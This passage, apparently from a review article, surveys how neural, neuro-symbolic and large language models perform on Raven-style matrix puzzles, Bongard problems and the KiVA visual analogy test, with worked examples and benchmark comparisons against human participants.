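OCRA handles such shifts, but it also did poorly in Puebla and Bowers' tests. After training on SVRT outlines, it averaged 73.9% on the same/different task with the 13 sets of new shapes and 62.5% on the relation-matching task. ResNet-50 scored 68.9% and 62.6%. GAMR scored highest on same/different, at 79.8%. Accuracy varied widely from one set to another. GAMR, for instance, did worst on filled shapes, while the CLIP network did well on them. Puebla and Bowers conclude from this variation that these networks respond mainly to the surface features of objects.

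These results don't necessarily contradict OCRA's scores on characters. Two different characters usually differ in many ways, whereas two rectangles in the new sets differ only in height or only in width, and two straight lines only in length. A vision component trained on irregular outlines may produce almost the same vector for two such lines. OCRA would then classify them as the same even if it had learned the relation perfectly. We can't tell from the overall scores whether this happened or OCRA failed to learn an abstract relation. One way to find out would be to check whether the vectors of two different lines are distinguishable before the comparison.

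OCRA's comparison is built for sameness and gives the same value whichever of two objects comes first, so it doesn't directly express an order rule such as "larger than". Slot Abstractor can weight the two objects differently, so its comparison can depend on which comes first. It still scored near chance on PGM's held-out shape colours, which shows that a suitable form of comparison is not enough on its own.

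### Many objects and natural images

OCRA compares every object with every other and then looks for patterns among all the comparisons, so its work grows roughly as *n*⁴ for *n* objects. Six objects give 36 comparisons and 1,296 pairs of comparisons, while the 144 objects that a PGM puzzle can contain give 20,736 comparisons and about 430 million pairs. Mondal and colleagues could not train OCRA on PGM because training on even one puzzle at a time required more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on their processor.

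Slot Abstractor avoids the second step. It keeps one vector per object and updates it repeatedly from that object's comparisons with the others, so its computation grows only as *n*². It can track several relations at once, which PGM requires. SLOT-DWN's computation also grows as *n*², but its largest test had nine objects. The number of objects it can handle is fixed after training, and it relies on sorting them from top to bottom and left to right, which may not work when objects overlap or form no clear grid.

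Results with more realistic images are mixed. Webb, Mondal and Cohen recreated two of their tasks with computer-rendered solid objects. Training used small and medium rubber cubes in four colours, and the test used large metal spheres and cylinders in four other colours.

| Network | Matching a relation (chance 50%) | Identity rules (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| GAMR | 70.4% | 74.2% |
| Slot transformer | 87.5% | 78.8% |
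| OCRA | 93.3% | 77.1% |
| Slot Abstractor | **96.3%** | **91.6%** |

Transfer to objects with a new shape, size, colour and material was good, but the relational bottleneck mattered less than it did with characters. On identity rules, the slot transformer, which has no such bottleneck, did slightly better than OCRA.

Mondal and colleagues tested Slot Abstractor on V-PROM, a set of matrix puzzles made from photographs. It scored 67.7%, compared with 51.2% for the best earlier network. Because ordinary slot attention works less well on natural images, they used a different vision component, built on a large network pretrained on such images. They tested only V-PROM's neutral regime, so the score shows that the design can handle photographs, but not that it can apply a rule to kinds of object missing from training.

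## Matrix solvers that are given the rules

OCRA and similar networks have a comparison built into their design, but they still learn from examples which patterns of comparisons matter. Other researchers have also built in the rules. In their neuro-symbolic solvers, a neural network identifies the attributes in each panel and a symbolic part applies explicit rules to them. The best-known are PrAE, ALANS and NVSA. When NVSA's designers withheld one pairing of rule and attribute at a time, it scored at least 99.9% on seven of the eleven pairings and about 80% on the other four. How impressive these scores are depends on how much of the problem the designers had already solved.

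### One puzzle, step by step

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) introduced PrAE in *Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution*. PrAE finds the rule that best explains the given panels (abduction), then applies that rule to predict the missing one (execution).

PrAE's network looks at each panel separately and gives probabilities instead of a single reading. For example, it estimates how likely each region of the panel is to contain an object, and from this it calculates the probability that the panel has one object, two objects and so on. Suppose that it produces these readings for a puzzle with a 3×3 grid in each panel:

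| Number of objects | First panel | Second panel | Third panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 (80%) or 4 (20%) |
| Row 3 | 3 | 4 (90%) or 5 (10%) | ? |

The symbolic part then tries every rule on its list. The fit of a rule is the total probability of all the readings that obey it:

fit(rule) = Σ *P*(reading of panel 1) × … × *P*(reading of panel 8).

"Constant" and "distribution of three" fit none of the possible readings. A progression in steps of one requires four objects at the end of row 2 and four in the middle of row 3, so its fit is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Addition requires five objects at the end of row 2 but allows either reading in row 3, so its fit is 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. After rescaling the fits to sum to 100%, addition has a probability of 82% and progression 18%.

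PrAE chooses addition and applies it to row 3, which gives a 90% probability of seven objects and a 10% probability of eight. It does the same for position, type, size and colour, then picks the answer whose readings are closest to all these predictions.

### Why the rules carry over to other attributes

The rules in the symbolic part relate positions on a numbered list. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture*, make this explicit by writing RAVEN's numerical rules as different settings of one equation. If *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ are the values in a row, the rules are:

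| Rule | Condition |
|---|---|
| Constant | *v*₂ − *v*₁ = 0 and *v*₃ − *v*₂ = 0 |
| Progression | *v*₂ − *v*₁ and *v*₃ − *v*₂ are both +1, +2, −1 or −2 |
| Arithmetic | *v*₃ − *v*₁ − *v*₂ = 0, or *v*₃ − *v*₁ + *v*₂ = 0 |
| Distribution of three | *v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ has the same total in every row |

None of these conditions depends on which attribute is involved, so the calculation would be exactly the same if the numbers in the puzzle above were shades of grey. PrAE and NVSA also fix the rules before training, and only the network that reads the pictures learns. Deleting every training puzzle in which shade increases therefore does not change the rule "increases".

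The network can still misread an object's shade, because it isn't given the shades and has to learn them from the correct answers and from labels for the rule that governs each attribute. If it always swapped shades 3 and 5, the "constant" and "distribution of three" rules would still work, because they only require the network to tell shades apart, but progression and arithmetic would fail, because they depend on the order and spacing of the shades. Training might not correct this mistake unless it included puzzles that apply progression or arithmetic to shade.

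### NVSA on unseen pairings

NVSA, the neuro-vector-symbolic architecture, follows the same steps as PrAE but represents values as long vectors. It uses a base vector **e** to represent 2 as **e**² and 3 as **e**³. An operation called binding combines these into **e**⁵, which adds the values. Because binding also works on weighted mixtures of vectors, NVSA can process all possible readings of a panel at once.

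This saves a lot of computation. A 3×3 grid can be filled in 511 ways, so "distribution of three" has more than 260 million versions for position alone. On 2,000 puzzles with such grids, an unrestricted version of PrAE's reasoning took 10.7 days and NVSA's took 63 minutes. With the correct attribute values as input, their accuracy was almost the same, at 97.5% and 96.9%.

*A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* tests NVSA on unseen pairings of rule and attribute, using I-RAVEN's left-right layout. For each pairing, the researchers removed every training puzzle that contained it and tested NVSA only on puzzles with it. The table shows the accuracy for each withheld pairing except arithmetic on type, which has no result.

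| Withheld rule | On type | On size | On colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Distribution of three | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Progression | 81.8% | 100% | 81.7% |
| Arithmetic | not tested | 77.8% | 80.9% |

Two ordinary networks, LEN and CoPINet, scored between 22.0% and 38.8% on the nine pairings for which they have results.

All four of NVSA's lower scores involve progression or arithmetic. Its designers suggest that it may need these rules in training to learn all the attribute values properly, which fits the example of the swapped shades. When progression on type was withheld, none of the remaining rules on type depended on the order of the shapes.

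NVSA's four lower scores are also weaker evidence of transfer than they look. Each panel in this layout has two objects with three attributes each. If I-RAVEN's program picks the three altered attributes evenly from these six, any given attribute is unaltered in half the puzzles. A solver that ignored that attribute would then score ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%, or somewhat less where both objects follow the withheld pairing. The four scores are only 3 to 7 points above 75%, so they could reflect very little transfer, but the other seven scores can't be explained this way.

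### What the designers supplied

Both solvers depend on a good deal of prior knowledge. Their designers listed the attributes and their possible values, such as five types, six sizes and ten shades, specified how each layout divides a panel, and wrote the rules by hand. *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures* (2024) notes that even NVSA's designers had to carefully choose suitable operations for each rule.

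The training puzzles also came with rule labels. PrAE had difficulty learning from correct answers alone, because early in training its network could not identify the attributes well enough for the rules to help. In the PrAE paper, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal method would discover the rules itself.

### Solvers that work out the rules

ALANS, from a team that included several of PrAE's designers, replaces the handwritten operations with ones that it works out afresh for each puzzle. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Algebraic Representation for Systematic Generalization in Abstract Reasoning*, represent an attribute's values as matrices in the mathematical sense, grids of numbers that can be multiplied. Multiplying by the same matrix always moves from one value to the next. For a rule that combines two panels, ALANS looks for an operator *T* such that

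*M*(*v*₁) × *T* × *M*(*v*₂) ≈ *M*(*v*₃)

in the first two rows, where *M*(*v*) is the matrix for value *v*. It then applies *T* to the third row. The designers still list the attributes, provide rule labels and specify whether a rule can involve one, two or three values.

The team tested ALANS on unfamiliar rules instead of unfamiliar pairings. In one test, training included only the "constant" and "progression" rules, and every test puzzle used arithmetic. With I-RAVEN's method of generating answers, ALANS scored 65.6% and the best ordinary network scored 29.1%. ALANS scored 64.8% and 65.9% in two similar tests. Its matrices are ordered so that each value is one step from the next. When the researchers replaced them with unrelated matrices, its average over the three tests fell from 65.4% to 45.2%, so the ordering accounted for a large part of its advantage.

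*Towards Learning Abductive Reasoning using VSA Distributed Representations* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2024) describes ARLC, a solver that learns its rules from examples without rule labels. Its designers supply only a template, which adds as many as six values and subtracts as many as six others. Training determines which panels the values come from. The "distribution of three" rule, for instance, can become "add up another row, then subtract the first two values in this one". If one row contains 3, 5 and 8, and the next begins with 8 and 3, the missing value is (3 + 5 + 8) − (8 + 3) = 5.

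ARLC uses a single set of five rules for all attributes and has 480 trainable parameters. On ordinary I-RAVEN puzzles, it scored 92.4% whether it learned the rules or its designers programmed them in. The researchers then trained it on some pairings of rule and attribute in the centre layout and tested it on the others. It scored between 98.6% and 100% on each of the eleven unseen pairings, where a solver that ignored the affected attribute would score 50%.

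However, ARLC receives the correct attribute values from I-RAVEN's records instead of images, so this test leaves out the step of reading attributes from images, which may have caused NVSA's lower scores. ARLC's template also can't express every rule. Some position rules shift a whole pattern of objects around the grid or combine two patterns, which is hard to capture by adding and subtracting values. This is the main reason ARLC scored only 80.0% on 3×3 grids.

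RAISE, from Shi, Li and Xue's *Towards Generative Abstract Reasoning* (2024), comes closer to learning both the attributes and the rules from pictures. It divides its description of a picture into separate parts, one of which may come to record size and another colour. For each part, it selects a rule from a store of learned rules kept outside these parts and predicts the missing value. It then draws the missing panel. RAISE needs no attribute labels, but it does need rule labels for 5% of the puzzles in the simpler layouts and for all of them in the 2×2 and 3×3 grids.

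Shi and colleagues gave RAISE two tests with withheld pairings:

- In the centre layout, training never includes "constant" on size.
- In the layout with one object inside another, training never includes arithmetic or distribution of three on the type, size or colour of the inner object.

They report that RAISE kept relatively high accuracy in both tests, and explain that it can apply "constant" to size after learning the rule from other attributes. The second test is less strict than it sounds, because it does not withhold these rules from the outer object. A network that has learned addition on the outer object's size only needs to apply it to another object's size. Three of the solvers compared scored between 4.6% and 19.5%, but they also averaged only 6.4% to 17.5% on ordinary RAVEN puzzles, so their low scores are weak evidence about transfer.

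The table summarises what each solver's designers provided.

| Solver | Attributes and values | Rules | Rule labels in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrAE, NVSA | Listed in advance, read from pictures | Written by hand | Yes |
| ALANS | Listed in advance, read from pictures | Worked out for each puzzle | Yes |
| ARLC | Given directly, without pictures | Learned within a template | No |
| RAISE | Learned from pictures | Learned | For 5% to 100% of puzzles |

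### Errors in seeing and errors in reasoning

PrAE and ALANS output what they detect in each puzzle and which rule they select, so researchers can examine perception and rule selection separately. In one experiment, PrAE was trained only on 2×2 grids and tested on all seven I-RAVEN layouts. It scored 96.3% on left-right puzzles and 97.4% on up-down puzzles, above the human averages for the same layouts in RAVEN. It scored 45.6% on 3×3 grids.

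The rules were the same in every layout, but small errors in reading the pictures compounded as the number of objects grew. If a network assigns a probability of 90% to each object's shade, it assigns only 66% to the shades of all four objects in a full 2×2 grid, and 39% to those of all nine in a full 3×3 grid. PrAE identified the rule for colour in 85.4% of the puzzles with 2×2 grids and in 45.7% of those with 3×3 grids.

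ALANS has a similar weakness. When it was given the correct attribute values instead of having to read them from the images, its score on the arithmetic test rose from 65.6% to 86.6%. Misreading the images therefore caused more than half of its errors.

### Matrices as text

Language models can attempt the same puzzles if someone first turns the pictures into words or digits. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu tested language models on "digit matrices", in which numbers stand for attributes such as type, size and colour, and the models did about as well as people. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), who describe this work in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, caution that a similar score doesn't show that the model reasons as people do, and that results can change with the wording or layout of the prompt.

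Converting a matrix to text also removes part of the task, because the text lists shade as one of a few numbers, while a person looking at the matrix has to notice that shade might matter. The language model receives the attributes, as ARLC does, but has to find the rules itself.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, averaged 86.5% on I-RAVEN in this form, according to the comparison by Camposampiero and colleagues. In the centre layout, it scored lowest on arithmetic, with 71.6% for size and 65.8% for colour. It scored between 86.0% and 94.7% on the other rules. None of these pairings of rule and attribute were deliberately held out of GPT-3's training.

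I-RAVEN-X, a harder version from 2025, is also given as text. It has rows of ten panels instead of three and attributes with up to 1,000 values. Its hardest form imitates imperfect vision by adding irrelevant attributes with random values and replacing exact values with probabilities. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) compares ARLC with two models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

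| Solver | I-RAVEN | I-RAVEN-X with uncertain values |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 86.6% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6% | 23.2% |
| ARLC | 98.6% | 88.0% |

On the harder puzzles, o3-mini's accuracy was close to chance, although it wrote 3.4 times as much reasoning as on I-RAVEN. Uncertain values caused more trouble than longer rows and wider ranges, which reasoning models handled better than earlier language models did.

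The comparison favours ARLC, whose designers built it for these rules and for input given as probabilities. A language model has to work out from the prompt what the probabilities mean and then keep track of many possible readings in writing. Both language models date from January 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

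### Do built-in rules assume away the problem?

One objection is that Raven's test is meant to measure the ability to find the rule, and a solver with a complete list of rules only has to check which one fits. Zhang and colleagues make this criticism of earlier symbolic solvers in the ALANS paper, writing that direct access to the logical operations "simplifies the problem". Camposampiero and colleagues add that PrAE and NVSA need complete knowledge of the domain, which may not be available outside a puzzle set.

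ARLC's results partly answer this objection. It learned its rules from examples and still applied them to unseen pairings almost perfectly. An ordinary neural network (a multilayer perceptron) in the same comparison also received the correct attribute values, so its errors did not come from vision. It scored between 14.8% and 75.0%, and on eight of the eleven pairings it did worse than the 50% a solver could get by ignoring the affected attribute. ARLC probably did better because it uses one set of rules for all attributes, so whatever it learns about size also applies to colour. The networks that fail on held-out pairings are not guaranteed to transfer what they learn between attributes.

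The objection is stronger for attributes. ARLC, PrAE, ALANS and NVSA can apply a rule to shade because their designers put shade on their list of attributes and numbered its values in order. In the ALANS paper, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of a fixed and known set of values for each attribute may not hold in the real world. None of these four solvers could find a progression in an attribute missing from its list, such as the thickness of an outline. RAISE doesn't use such a list, but it depends on rule labels to help it work out what the attributes are.

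Even a solver with the right list can learn to ignore an attribute. In PGM, most attributes follow no rule in a given puzzle, so NVSA includes a small network that learns which ones to count when choosing an answer. If trained on the held-out shape-colour regime, this network would probably learn to give shape colour no weight. NVSA could then identify the rule and predict the right colour, but still ignore that colour when it picks an answer. The reported PGM results cover only the neutral regime, where NVSA scored 68.3%.

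## Bongard problems and new visual concepts

A solver that works from a fixed list of attributes can't find a rule that depends on an attribute missing from the list. Bongard problems, which the Russian computer scientist Mikhail Bongard introduced in 1967, test whether a solver can discover the relevant feature. Each problem shows two small sets of pictures, and the solver has to say how they differ. The best general-purpose model in a 2024 study solved 43 of Bongard's 100 problems, slightly fewer than the average person, and often couldn't sort the pictures by a rule it had named. In 2026, two leading models beat the human average by more than 12 percentage points on new problems made from aerial and satellite photographs.

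### A worked example

Bongard's problem 8 has six pictures on each side. This simplified version has three.

| Left side | Right side |
|---|---|
| A large outlined circle near the right edge | A small outlined circle near the left edge |
| A small black square near the right edge | A large black square near the left edge |
| A long zigzag near the right edge | A short zigzag near the left edge |

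The rule is that figures in the left set sit at the right of their pictures, while figures in the right set sit at the left. The type and size of the figures don't separate the sets, since both have a circle, a square and a zigzag, and both have large and small figures. "Each picture contains one figure" doesn't separate them either, because it is true of both. In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024) gave Bongard's original version of the problem to 20 people, and 18 found the rule.

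The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularised these puzzles in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where he imagined a program that could solve them. As Hodges (2026) explains in *Bongard Problems*, the program would have to discard descriptions that are true but don't distinguish the two sides, and revise its descriptions of individual pictures after comparing several. In problem 10, for example, the outlines on the left are only roughly triangular and those on the right only roughly four-sided, so a solver with a strict definition of "triangle" would miss the rule.

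The panels of a matrix form a sequence, and the difficulty is mostly in finding how they are related. The pictures in a Bongard problem have no order, and the solver always has to find a property that everything on one side has and nothing on the other side has. That property can be almost anything visible, including attributes that few people would think to list before seeing the problem. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of problem 19, where the figures on one side have a horizontal "neck" and those on the other have a vertical one.

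### How Bongard-LOGO generates problems

A hundred problems are too few to train a neural network. Nie, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Bongard-LOGO*, therefore wrote a program that generated 12,000. It draws each figure in LOGO, a programming language in which a "turtle" moves across the screen and leaves a line behind it. Every stroke is one command, such as

line(zigzag, 0.500, 0.500).

The command gives the kind of stroke (line or arc), its style, and its length and angle, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In the five styles, the stroke is plain, zigzag, or made up of small circles, squares or triangles.

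| Type of problem | Number | What the pictures on one side share |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 3,600 | The same sequence of strokes, which usually forms a shape with no name |
| Basic shape | 4,000 | One or two of 627 hand-designed shapes, such as a fan and a trapezoid |
| Abstract | 4,400 | One or more of 25 attributes, such as "convex" or "symmetric" |

The size, position and orientation of a figure never matter. Stroke style matters only in free-form problems, where the wrong pictures may differ from the right ones by a single zigzag. In the other types, a trapezoid made of small circles still counts as a trapezoid. The solver also has to work out from the other pictures how generally to describe a figure. An equilateral triangle may be an example of "equilateral triangle" in one problem and of "convex" in another.

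The solver studies six pictures from each side and then decides which side a new picture belongs to, without having to name the rule. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### New combinations and a new attribute

Nie and colleagues used 9,300 problems for training, 900 for validation and 1,800 for testing. The test problems fall into four sets, each with a different kind of novelty.

| Test set | Problems | What is new |
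|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 600 | Figures with one more stroke than the longest in training |
| Basic shape | 480 | Combinations of two shapes |
| Attribute pairs | 400 | 20 pairs of attributes that training includes only separately |
| New attribute | 320 | "Has eight straight lines", alone or with other attributes |

They tested six networks trained by meta-learning, that is, on many small tasks. ProtoNet, one of the simplest, turns each picture *x* into a vector *f*(*x*) and averages the vectors on each side. If **a** and **b** are the two averages, it assigns a new picture to the left side when

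distance(*f*(*x*), **a**) < distance(*f*(*x*), **b**).

ProtoNet learns *f* during training, but afterwards *f* maps a given picture to the same vector in every problem. ProtoNet therefore can't compare pictures by convexity alone in one problem and by the number of lines alone in the next.

The team also trained an ordinary image network and a version of WReN, the network Barrett and colleagues built for matrices. These are the 2020 results, in per cent.

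| Solver | Training problems | Free-form | Basic shape | Attribute pairs | New attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAIL | 59.2 | 56.3 | 60.2 | 60.1 | 61.3 |
| ProtoNet | 73.3 | 64.6 | 72.4 | 62.4 | **65.4** |
| MetaOptNet | 75.9 | 60.3 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 63.3 |
| ANIL | 69.7 | 56.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 | 61.0 |
| Meta-Baseline, trained from scratch | 75.4 | **66.3** | **73.3** | 63.5 | 63.9 |
| Meta-Baseline, with earlier visual training | **81.2** | 65.9 | 72.2 | **63.9** | 64.7 |
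| WReN | 78.7 | 50.1 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 54.3 |
| Ordinary image network | 61.4 | 51.9 | 56.6 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| People, "expert" | – | 92.1 | 99.3 | 90.7 (both sets) | 90.7 (both sets) |
| People, "amateur" | – | 88.0 | 90.0 | 71.0 (both sets) | 71.0 (both sets) |

WReN solved 78.7% of its training problems but scored close to chance on all four test sets, so it had not learned how to infer a new concept from twelve pictures.

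Most networks did slightly better on the new attribute than on new pairs of familiar ones. But the new attribute, "eight straight lines", resembles a new value of a known attribute more than a wholly new concept. Training included other attributes about the number of straight lines, and Nie and colleagues chose this one because they expected it to need little extrapolation. The main comparison has no separate score for familiar attributes in new pictures, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from novelty.

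The human scores come from only 12 people, each of whom answered 20 problems from each test set. The "experts" studied the instructions carefully, normally for 30 to 60 minutes, while the "amateurs" skimmed or ignored them. On abstract problems, the amateurs scored only about six points higher than the best network did on the new attribute. The experts scored nearly 20 points higher than the amateurs, so much of the human advantage on these problems depended on understanding the task.

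### Bongard-LOGO scores since 2020

*D4C* (2024), a paper on training networks for matrices and Bongard-LOGO, still describes machine learning as far behind people on Bongard problems. The leaderboard site Wizwand lists April 2026 results on its pages for free-form problems (*Abstract Reasoning on Bongard-LOGO (FF)*), basic shapes (*Abstract Reasoning on Bongard-LOGO (BD)*) and abstract problems (*Abstract Reasoning on Bongard-LOGO (HD)*).

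| Solver | Free-form | Basic shape | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method with symbolic input, 2026 | 79.3% | 72.0% | 61.1% |
| Baseline that sees the pictures, 2026 | 62.6% | 57.1% | 57.5% |
| Best network of Nie and colleagues, 2020 | 66.3% | 73.3% | 63.9% and 65.4% |

The symbolic methods receive a description of the figures instead of the pictures, which removes most of the visual work. Even so, they beat the 2020 networks only on free-form problems. On abstract problems, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 scored 50.1% from the pictures, which is chance level. These scores are only roughly comparable, because the methods may not have used the same test problems or training. Wizwand's lists also omit some higher scores, including the 73.3% from 2020, so they don't establish the current record. None of the listed scores is close to the careful human participants' scores.

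### General-purpose models on Bongard's original problems

Wüst and colleagues gave Bongard's 100 problems to eight general-purpose models in their original form, where the solver states a rule for each side. Each model made three attempts at every problem. OpenAI's o1 solved 43 on average, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 31. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each solved 25, and the other four solved between 7 and 16. GPT-4o also marked the answers, including its own, and agreed with human markers 91% of the time.

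The 20 people attempted problems 2 to 100, since problem 1 served as the example. They solved 47% on average, and the best solved 68. People and o1 had different strengths.

| Type of rule | Example | People | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Convex or concave | 53.8% | 76.7% |
| Size | Large or small figures | 53.2% | 66.7% |
| Number | One figure or two | 35.9% | 42.2% |
| Sameness | Identical or different figures | 46.9% | 28.6% |
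| Spatial | One figure above another | 45.9% | 17.1% |

Wüst and colleagues suggest that o1 benefited from broad knowledge of geometric ideas such as convexity, which some participants may not have known. Its weakness was spatial relations.

The human average depends heavily on who takes part and under what conditions. In an earlier laboratory study by Depeweg and colleagues, five university students, who could not skip a problem for the first two minutes, solved 42 of 49 problems on average. The participants whom Wüst and colleagues recruited online for the 2024 study solved only 20 of the same 49, and spent an average of 49 seconds on a problem before skipping it. A model with 43 correct answers is close to the online group but far below what motivated students would probably achieve.

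Langenfeld and colleagues later tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 44 of the 99 problems numbered 2 to 100 unaided. They raised this to 51 by having the model propose up to twelve rules per problem and write short programs to check them. For "elongated" against "compact", a program can measure how closely a figure resembles a circle, but the model can't easily choose the cut-off between the two. A search procedure therefore tries different values and keeps the one that best separates the example pictures. If no program gets at least 90% of the examples right, the model classifies the pictures directly.

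The system still failed on some combinations of familiar concepts. In one set of pictures in problem 75, a triangle lies on the concave side of an arc. Models had done at least as well as people on earlier problems about triangles and concavity, but this system never produced the combined rule. Fifteen of the 20 people in the 2024 study found it.

### Can a model that names the rule also sort the pictures?

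In a separate test, Wüst and colleagues gave the models the descriptions that distinguished the two sides and asked which one fitted each picture. A model passed only if it sorted all twelve pictures correctly. In the next table, a problem counts as solved if the model found the rule in at least two of three attempts.

| Model | Found the rule | Sorted all twelve pictures | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
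| o1 | 44 | 24 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 24 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24 | 30 | 11 |

For nearly two thirds of the problems it solved, o1 could not sort every picture by the correct rule. The strict pass mark explains part of this, because a model that gets each picture right 95% of the time will sort all twelve correctly in only 0.95¹² = 54% of problems. But some failures were much worse. In problem 18, o1 found the rule in all three attempts, yet sorted only half the pictures correctly, no better than guessing.

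Problem 16, which contrasts clockwise and anticlockwise spirals, shows that a model can choose a rule without being able to apply it. Given a list of all 100 pairs of rules, o1 picked the right pair every time. But it correctly identified the direction of only six of the twelve spirals, and GPT-4o labelled all twelve clockwise. A model that recognises spirals can pick a rule about spirals from a list even if it can't tell which way they turn.

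Problem 8 produced the opposite result. Seven of the eight models correctly identified whether every figure was at the left or right of its picture, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 94% of the time. Yet none found the rule in any attempt, or included it when asked for 20 possible rules. The models could detect position, but they proposed features such as symmetry or curved lines as the difference between the two sides.

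Across all the problems, producing possible rules was easier than choosing between them. When o1 suggested 20 rules for each problem, the correct rule was among them for 72 problems, but o1 solved only 44. This helps explain why checking each proposed rule against the pictures improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score.

### The same concepts in realistic images

A model that has learned a concept such as "vertical" from line drawings should also recognise it in a tree, a building or a standing person. Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk (*Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2025) introduced Bongard-RWR, a set of 60 handmade problems that express Bongard's concepts in real photographs. They had found that models did better on existing problems about everyday scenes than on Bongard's drawings, but the everyday problems also had easier concepts, such as "a person driving a car".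 The new set therefore kept Bongard's abstract concepts and changed only the images.

Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Bongard-RWR+*, enlarged the set to 5,400 problems. One model described each photograph, another wrote 15 variations of the description, and an image generator drew them. Two reviewers discarded about 30% of the images because they did not clearly show the intended concept. For each of 54 source problems, the researchers then assembled ten left sides and ten right sides and paired each left side with each right side to make 100 new problems.

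InternVL2.5 did best of the four open-weight models tested. It chose the correct concept 91% of the time from two options and 57% from 16, where guessing would give 6%. With 16 options, it scored close to 75% on concepts of shape, size and branching but below 50% on contour, rotation and angle.

All four models scored between 48% and 50% when assigning a new picture to one of the two sides, no better than guessing. A simple program that compared overall image similarity did slightly better, at 52%. Choosing from a list is easier than sorting a new picture, which requires the model to tell the two sides apart. The wrong options in the list come from other problems, so a rough impression of the pictures is enough to eliminate many of them.

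Converting the pictures to text before solving the problems raised most scores, but only to between 51% and 58%. More varied pictures also helped. With 16 options, InternVL2.5 scored 50% on the problems with the most similar pictures and 62% on those with the most varied. If the pictures illustrating "vertical" all show trees, the rule could just as well be "nature", but a tree, a building and a person leave fewer possible rules. The study tested no leading proprietary models, so its scores are a poor guide to what the best models of 2026 can do.

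### Published answers and new problems

Bongard's problems and their solutions have been online for years, and developers don't disclose enough about their training data to rule out that models have seen them. A model could recognise a problem and recall its answer. This could explain some of o1's results, particularly the cases where it named a rule but couldn't apply it. But o1 can't have recalled every answer, since it failed on more than half the problems, including a simple one contrasting left with right.

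Langenfeld and colleagues tested for memorisation by swapping the two sides of each problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy at sorting pictures barely changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%. This is weak evidence about its ability to find rules, because the model was given the rule in both versions. A model that had memorised the original solution could also answer correctly by swapping that solution's two halves.

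New problems provide a better test. *BMRS* (June 2026) introduced 122 problems made from satellite and aerial photographs. The solver again has to state the rule in words, so it can't score well by guessing. *BMRS* tested two of the leading models of the time, along with open models and models built for remote sensing.

| Solver | Correct |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.9% |
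| People, average of 113 participants | 74.5% |
| Best open general-purpose model | 42.6% |
| Best model built for remote sensing | 20.5% |

ChatGPT solved 109 of the 122 problems and Gemini 106, and both led the human participants by a wider margin. Human experts marked all the participants' answers, while another model marked most of the models' answers and was right 93% of the time in a check. Even if the other 7% were all errors in ChatGPT's favour, its true score would be about 82%. The participants came from the academic community and had no time limit, although they could skip a problem after one minute.

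Unlike the 2024 models, these two could reliably find the relevant feature without a list of options, and they could not have remembered the answers, because the team had just made the problems. The concepts were less novel, however. Some problems involve distinguishing boats from aircraft, and others adapt Bongard's own rules, such as rectangular versus round. People found the spatial problems hardest, solving 53.3% of them, compared with 85.4% of those about object identity.

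Bongard-LOGO's free-form problems are a stricter test of new concepts because their shapes usually have no name, so a model can't solve them by finding a familiar word that fits one side. The BMRS team did not test ChatGPT 5.5 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on such shapes, so the models' success with aerial photographs does not show how well they would learn a visual concept that has no ready description.

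## Visual analogies solved by children, adults and models

Kid-inspired Visual Analogies (KiVA) is a test with much simpler rules than Bongard's, such as "the object turns red" or "one object disappears". The solver sees an everyday object change and then has to identify the same change in a different object. Children aged three to five did this well. The first general-purpose models tested could often describe the change but couldn't identify it in the new object. In a 2026 study of three later models, one beat the children's average at identifying the change in a new object, while another scored only slightly above chance.

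### One item and its three questions

*KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) has 1,400 items made from 3D models of household objects and other things that young children often come across. An object may turn red, green or blue, double or halve in height and width, rotate by 90 or 180 degrees, or become its mirror image. In the number items, one or two objects appear or disappear. The team drew on a 2020 developmental study by Goddu and colleagues and chose changes that even three-year-olds can understand.

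Suppose that an item shows three bowls becoming two. The solver then answers three questions, with options like these:

| Question | Possible answers | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | The number, the size, or nothing | 25% |
| How did it change? | One object fewer, or one object more | 33% |
| Which new pair of pictures shows the same change? | Three apples become two, three become four, or three become one | 33% |

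Each question also allows the answer "doesn't apply". A solver who misses the first question skips the second and goes straight to the third.

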